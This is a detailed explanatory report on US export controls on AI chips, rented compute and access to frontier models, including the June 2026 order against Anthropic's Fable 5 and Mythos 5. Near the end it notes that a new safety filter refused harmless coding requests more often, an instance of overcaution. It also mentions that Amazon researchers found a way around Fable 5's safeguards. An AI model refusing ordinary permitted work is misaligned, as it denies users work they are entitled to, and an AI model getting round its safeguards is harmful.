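# Export controls and API restrictions on frontier AI, and the interests of the labs that support them

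## What can be restricted, and how AI capability spreads

Export controls and API restrictions on frontier AI limit who may buy advanced AI chips, rent computing power or use frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The United States government sets the export controls, which have grown since October 2022 and aim mainly at China. AI companies set the API restrictions by deciding which customers in which countries may use the models they run. Some of the American companies that build frontier models support these limits and also stand to profit from them, because a shortage of chips weakens their rivals.

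### How a frontier model is made and sold

A developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images and computer code. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds this material to a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, and the network learns to predict what comes next in a sequence. After each error, the training software adjusts the strength of the connections. These strengths are numbers called weights, which make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it.

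The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which follows, the developer has the model imitate good answers and rewards it for solving problems correctly. This takes less computing power and more human labour than pre-training.

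Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Every answer a model gives uses compute, and recent models use more per answer because they work through intermediate steps first. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how much a lab can train and how many customers it can serve.

A developer can release the finished model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The provider can then monitor the requests and refuse customers. Or the developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone may then download it, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer can no longer control how it is used. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, whose standard definition requires an account of the training data. *The State of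 Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, covers sixteen notable open releases and finds none that met this requirement.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, used outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune its V3 model, reportedly for about $10,000 on top of the undisclosed cost of pre-training. Since distillation requires only a model's answers, a paying customer can also use it on someone else's model, with or without permission.

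### The channels of diffusion

Capability diffusion is the spread of frontier models' capabilities to developers and users who did not build the models. It happens through several channels, and restrictions affect some of them much more than others.

| Channel | Tool that acts on it | What escapes the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought or smuggled | Export licences and criminal enforcement | Chips that Chinese firms make themselves |
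| Compute rented abroad | Licences for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese firms | Rentals too small to count as "significant" |
| Model outputs used as training data | Providers' terms of use, account checks and blocking | Requests through false accounts and resellers |
| Stolen weights | Company security | Any copy already taken |
| Published weights | None, once the weights are online | Everything |
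| Published research | None | Everything |
| People who change jobs | Deemed-export rules, in part | Citizens, permanent residents and uncontrolled know-how |

Most of the government's effort goes into the top two rows. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, describes compute as the most important ingredient in AI and argues that talent, data and better algorithms are worth little without enough of it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, so this ranking suits its case. A simpler reason to target chips is that they are physical goods with serial numbers and have to be shipped across borders, which makes them easier to track than ideas.

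Some chips reach China lawfully. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. Other chips are smuggled in. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips.

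A developer who cannot import chips can rent access to them remotely, sending work to a distant data centre without ever receiving the chips. For years American rules covered the shipment of chips but not their rental. Since November 19, 2026, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Renting and smuggling can also involve the same firm. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, is also suspected of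 diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Distillation gets around the chip rules in a different way, because a developer trains on a model's outputs and doesn't need the model itself. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours strong countermeasures, stresses that American labs' heavy spending on protecting their weights does nothing to prevent it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published by an industry body of frontier developers, notes that a developer's gains depend partly on how many outputs it can collect and partly on how much compute it has to train on them. A chip shortage therefore slows distillation without blocking it. Stealing the weights would make that training unnecessary, and RAND, a research institute, warns that it would give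 an attacker a nearly unrestrained ability to misuse the model.

Federal export rules don't cover unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restriction. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting them on an open website is enough. This exclusion applies to research papers and, on a plain reading, to downloadable model weights. It has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a firearm, so the government could in principle add one for AI. The closest it has come is BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which controlled the weights of certain advanced models whose makers keep them private. The law firm King & Spalding noted at the time that open-weight models were exempt. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and it formally removed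 the control on weights in November 2026. According to Mozilla, Washington also debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Even a ban would have had limited reach. It could have stopped American developers from posting new weights, but people around the world had already copied the existing files, and it would not have covered the strongest open-weight models, which come from China.

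People also carry knowledge with them. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists exemptions for citizens, permanent residents, certain protected persons, and fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. The rule therefore doesn't apply when an engineer with a green card moves from one American lab to another, taking what she remembers about how to run a large training job.

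### Slowing diffusion and preventing it

People often defend or attack restrictions as if the aim were to keep a capability out of certain hands for good. With most of these channels the realistic aim is delay. The reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write the relationship as

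performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer invests, f_h turns the money into computing operations (how good and how cheap the chips are), and f_a turns operations into performance (how good the algorithms are). Both functions improve with time, and two things follow. A given performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it; this is the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets move ahead again; this is the performance effect. Capabilities spread and the leaders keep leading, both at once.

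A chip control worsens f_h for the developers it targets but does little to f_a, which keeps improving as long as researchers publish. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that, in image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed result every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Suppose the same pace held for frontier models and a control left a developer with a quarter of its rival's compute. That developer would reach any given capability two halvings, or about eighteen months, later. Cutting its compute to an eighth would add only nine more months. Delaying a capability by ten years through this means alone would require a compute gap of about ten thousand to one.

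In practice, leading labs keep some of their best methods secret, which lengthens the delay, while distillation shortens it. It is probably still true that each further step of restriction adds a fixed delay, and that none permanently stops capabilities from spreading.

The capability lag, meaning the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a follower's model, is currently a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by taking each open-weight model's test score and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier, because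 a lag measured this way grows daily until a new open-weight release reduces it. The lag also varies by skill, and Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one for cyber capabilities. Labs may also reach a score privately well before they sell the model, which would make the true lags longer than the measured ones.

The value of having a few months before a capability spreads depends on what people do with them. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and favors using it to prepare rather than trying to stop the spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also leans toward adaptation, arguing that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that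 such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Prevention has a precedent in nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the partial success of nuclear non-proliferation to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and notes that the effort involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but a much weaker one for running a model that somebody else has trained. They don't limit the copying of its weights at all, which is why Pilz and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible.

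### Making models and using them

Restrictions also differ in which activities they limit. Limits on chips and rented compute mainly hinder building models, because pre-training needs so much hardware in one place, and they affect the few organisations that could attempt it. API restrictions hinder use and can affect anyone, including banks, universities, hackers and whole countries. Chip controls don't stop a developer from using the best American model if its provider allows it, and people refused by every American provider can still download an open-weight model and run it at home.

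Making AI models and using them are hard to restrict separately. A lab with access to a frontier model can use it to develop its own, through distillation or by asking it for help with AI research. A lab that lacks chips may manage to train a strong model but be unable to serve it to many customers, so limits on making models can also limit their use. Labs that want chip controls tend to want limits on API access as well, because either restriction alone leaves a way around it.

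### The parties and what divides them

- Closed-model labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them.
- Open-model developers, such as Moonshot in China and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, publish weights and lose most if governments restrict publication.
- Chipmakers, Nvidia above all, lose sales whenever a control closes a market.
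- Cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, rent out compute and resell many developers' models, Chinese ones included.
- The US Commerce Department issues and enforces the export controls through BIS, although by BIS's own account the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule.
- Chinese labs, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance, are the main targets of the restrictions, and several of them publish weights.

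Some companies are in more than one of these businesses. Google sells a closed model, runs a cloud and designs its own chips. Amazon also runs a cloud and designs chips, and it has published the weights of Ergo. So it makes little sense to treat the AI industry as having a single position on export controls. A company's position may depend on which of its businesses earns the most.

The parties disagree about whether the restrictions work, in the sense of lengthening the capability lag, and about who gains from them. They also disagree about how far to trust the evidence, since much of it comes from companies with a financial stake in the answer.

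## How export controls on AI chips work

American export controls on chips are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends on whether American law applies to it, whether it is on the control list, where it is going, who will use it, and for what purpose.

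### From the chip to the licence

American export controls cover goods shipped from the United States, and the foreign direct product rule lets BIS apply them to some goods made abroad. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a shipment from Taiwan to China never enters the United States. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or of a factory that depends on American equipment. Nearly all advanced chips meet that test, because nearly all chip factories use American tools. A Malaysian company that sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese buyer may therefore need permission from the US government.

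The control list gives each kind of item a code, which determines the destinations that require a licence. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The chips need a licence for export to China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, among other destinations. The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in those countries, so a shipment to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as a shipment to its parent in Hangzhou would.

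End-use and end-user controls can also restrict a sale where the destination alone would not. BIS's Entity List names organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. BIS has also tried to extend the listing to these organisations' affiliates, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones this until January 10, 2027. The delay matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the chip rules already depend on where the parent company is headquartered. An end-use control depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the control by declining to ask.

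BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that one company without a published rule.

An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, because BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of denial and others case by case. BIS can move a chip from one treatment to the other without changing the control list, and much of the change since 2025 has happened this way.

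### Total processing performance

The chip controls need a measure of how powerful a chip is. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the work in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives them about the same score in either format. If the scores differ between formats, the highest one counts.

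Nvidia rates its H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Its brochures also print a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros and which the rules ignore.) Nvidia's rating already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS and only the bit length remains to be multiplied in. For the H100 and for the H20, a chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, this gives:

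H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of the entry. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A lower tier starts at 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 32 points below it.

The second test is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could assemble a large system from many small chips that each stay under the TPP limit. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the lower tier if its density reaches 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under this limit too. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9.

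TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate a model's answers, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory. The H20 can read about 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the most common version of the H100. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP and is much worse for training, but the difference is considerably smaller for serving users.

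### Four years of changing rules

The first controls, of October 2022, applied to a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same processing speed as the chips they replaced. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test for link speed with one for performance density, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to components. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes new entries for high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that sits next to an AI processor) and broader controls on foreign-made goods.

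In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. It gave easy terms to a small group of allies and limited the quantities that most other countries could buy. Small orders were exempt. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP) a year under this exemption, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

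BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with the rule. In May 2025, shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule but did not repeal it. According to Morrison Foerster, there were doubts about which parts still applied, because some had restated older guidance.

US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. By July the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.

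The rule that followed in January 2026 opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for review because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000. The rule sets three conditions (Federal Register, 2026): a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, the sales may not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. In nine months, the government went from stopping sales of the H20 to considering sales of a chip with nearly seven times its TPP.

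### The rule of November 19, 2026

Rented compute had stayed largely outside these rules because BIS concluded, in advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Congress has tried to change the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that the House had passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, after an earlier attempt stalled in the Senate.

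BIS acted without waiting for a new statute. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence requirement still applies to the chip. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of compute to customers from an embargoed country or Macau, directly or through a middleman. The November rule therefore controls remote access less directly than some accounts suggest, among them AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which describe it as treating remote access as an export.

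"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, which is roughly 760 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, or 333 B200s. This threshold is less than half the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders, but that allowance counted chips shipped to a buyer, while the threshold counts capacity that serves Chinese customers.

The threshold is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that frontier developers train on, but 758 chips are still useful. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A cluster just under the threshold would need about five months for the same run.

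An operator can't get under the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as one system. Operators that are not linked count separately, so on a plain reading a Chinese lab could still rent 700 H100s from each of several companies. The lab would have trouble using them for one large training run, which needs fast connections between all the chips, but could much more easily use them to serve customers or run separate experiments.

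The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre's chips were bought for European customers and it later starts renting a significant share of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies to foreign-made servers however small their share of American content.

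Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips that are already in Malaysia, but it can refuse to let the operator buy more. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable, so the deadline may be challenged in court.

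BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and it is mainly the customer who can see which they are doing.

The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the seller files reports. An American cloud company can thus equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Neither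 may rent out more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese firms without permission.

The rule also closes some routes a chip designer with a Chinese parent company could use to get advanced chips made abroad. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

Finally, the rule repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its entry for closed weights, 4E091. No other entry on the control list specifically covers AI model weights, so protecting closed weights falls mostly to the companies that hold them.

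BIS issued all this as an interim final rule. That let it skip the usual public comment before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and the threshold could still change.

The largest gap is inside the United States. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply when Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Texas. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres on American soil. Most of that is probably ByteDance, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. The estimated number of chips ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, and some may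 serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%. Chinese companies may also be wary of renting chips in the United States, because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily at home than abroad.

Officials review licence applications under the data-centre control case by case, so the rule could work almost as a ban or almost as a formality, depending on who decides. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall somewhere between bargaining with China over chips and enforcing the controls robustly. The research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarised by AIAIAI.FYI, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have already delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

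### Smuggling and enforcement

A typical smuggler buys servers through a company in a country to which exports need no licence, or states a false end user, and then sends them on to China. The five-country requirement targets the first method. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traces likely routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. The report covers purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

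Nobody knows exactly how many chips have been smuggled. The most careful public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the number through the end of 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a stronger chip counts as more than one. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

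Epoch AI started from indictments and investigative reporting, which together point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The low end of its range is close to that total, and the rest depends on a judgement of how much smuggling goes undetected, which could be far too high or too low. The documented total is also uncertain, because indictments contain unproven allegations and some missing chips may not be in China.

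Trade statistics offer a partial check, because two countries should record about the same value for goods shipped from one to the other. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, also for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs than to hide the origin from Chinese customs, so a gap in this direction is consistent with smuggling. It is also consistent with explanations other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone or the two customs offices classifying the same machine differently. At about $40,000 for each H100-class chip and its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 80,000 chips, a small part of Epoch AI's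 median estimate for all routes combined.

SemiAnalysis uses its own industry data to estimate a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China by December 2026. An H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s, or more computing power than that if many of the chips are newer. The figure covers most of another year and falls within Epoch AI's range, which mildly supports both estimates.

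The incentives to smuggle AI chips are strong. CNAS (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. That is evidence of demand for American chips more than of smuggling, since Chinese labs had also bought many lawfully and rented others. CNAS also estimated that the profits from just three reported smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's yearly enforcement budget, which is stronger evidence of the incentive to smuggle.

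Enforcement has since picked up. The Cipher Brief reports that in one investigation the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from a network that had received a similar sum by wire from China. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy fewer than 2,000 H100s. The Supermicro prosecution concerns fifty times as much money, and the suspicions about Megaspeed concern at least $7.5 billion worth of chips. These cases show that investigators can find large networks, though often only after the chips are gone.

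On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and physically having them. If he is right, customers who lose one option will turn to the other, so the November rule could increase demand for smuggled chips while making the Southeast Asian routes harder to use. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimates, told Rogelberg that he expects the smuggling networks to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

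## How access to frontier models is restricted

Chip controls don't affect a customer who only sends questions to a model and reads the answers. The company that runs the model usually decides whether to serve that customer. It may have standing rules about which countries it serves and who can own the customer, and it may offer a new model only to approved customers, a practice called gated release. The US government can also order a company to restrict access. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

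### Company access rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of the countries where customers may use their APIs, and none of the lists includes mainland China. American sanctions explain some of the omissions, such as North Korea, but the companies themselves chose to leave out China. Each provider enforces its list mainly by checking a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card, but a determined customer can get around these checks by using ones from a supported country.

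Cloud companies that resell a lab's models may not have to follow its list of supported countries unless their contracts with the lab require it. In July 2024 OpenAI tightened its blocking of API traffic from unsupported countries. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could keep using them through data centres outside China.

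A Chinese firm can get around a country-based restriction by signing up from Singapore. To prevent this, Anthropic began in September 2025 to refuse any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that China can legally oblige such firms to share data with its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to build competing models through distillation. The second argument concerns Anthropic's commercial interests as well as security.

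Under this test, Anthropic would turn away a Singapore company if a firm in Hangzhou held 60% of its shares. A 45% stake would not by itself exclude the company, although Anthropic describes the rule as aimed at control in general. Ownership is hard to verify because an API request does not show who owns the sender, so the provider has to rely on company registers and customers' declarations. Checking these is feasible for a large customer with a negotiated contract, but much less so for a small account that pays by card.

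OpenAI has put more effort into checking people's identities. Since April 2025 it has required organisations to verify themselves before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone has to submit a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder to run hundreds of false accounts, but it doesn't establish who owns the organisation. Otherwise OpenAI's and Google's published rules have depended mainly on where the customer is.

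All these rules are private contract terms. A provider can change them overnight and doesn't have to give a rejected customer a hearing. A customer who breaks them risks losing the account, while someone who violates an export control can go to prison.

### Gated release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, arguing that its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made it too dangerous to release broadly. It offered the model to partners it chose for Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to about forty other organisations it chose, all of which build or maintain important software.

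The purpose of restricting access was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a model of similar strength. This can protect people who never get access. If Microsoft uses the model to fix a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits. But other organisations' access does not help a bank or a ministry that runs software written in-house, because nobody outside will search that code for flaws, so these organisations lose the most when a provider excludes them.

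All eleven named partners were American. Britain's AI Security Institute received access to test the model, but other governments and most foreign companies had no established way to get it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials worried about partners with close links to China, and that the concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications provider.

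OpenAI runs a more open programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026. Security professionals can verify their identity and apply, and those OpenAI approves get fewer refusals when they ask about vulnerabilities. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with looser limits, for defenders who pass further checks. A small security firm has a better chance of getting access when it can apply than when it needs an invitation, though the lab decides in both cases.

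The government's role in model releases grew in June. OpenAI showed officials its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch, and at their request released it on June 26 to a small group of partners first. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government and that the arrangement was a short-term step. Semafor describes the partners as government-approved. The difference matters because a company that only reports its list to the government can still choose who is on it.

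### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

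Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

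The letter came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

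According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order. The firm represented a customer suing over the order, so it had a reason to stress the haste. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses fairly quickly, but it had no reliable way to check nationality. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and even a driving licence doesn't show citizenship. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

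The administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber skills, and some observers saw the order restricting Anthropic's models as a punishment. The history makes that suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it, and the administration did approach OpenAI about GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order, though with a request rather than an order.

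The government retreated in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, named in an annex to a new letter. Commerce exempted these trusted partners from needing a licence, though people often describe them as having been granted one. The letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), extended the exemption to the partners' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. On that wording, a Chinese citizen working for a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while the British government could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement mirrored Anthropic's own gated release. The main difference was that the government now approved who got access.

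On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to customers around the world the next day. Lutnick's letter lists three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

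In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report, but that the filter refused harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to let officials test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security before broad release, to send them its threat reports before publication, and to set aside compute for government research. It also said it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore still had influence over who could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

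Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for this and provides no hearing or appeal. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. The scheme looked less voluntary after June 12. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the scheme, according to S&P Global (2026).

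### The legal basis

One of the two powers Lutnick relied on comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the text published by Justia, Commerce can impose such a control by informing a person that a licence is required, so an is-informed letter is a legitimate instrument. But the power applies to technology the government has identified through a process that includes notice and public comment. Kessler testified that the letter went through no interagency review and said none was necessary. Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. According to an export-control expert cited by Reuters, the department had never used this power before.

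The other power concerns foreign military intelligence. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will support military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. These uses involve developing, running or maintaining listed military items. Lutnick did not explain which of these uses Fable 5 might serve.

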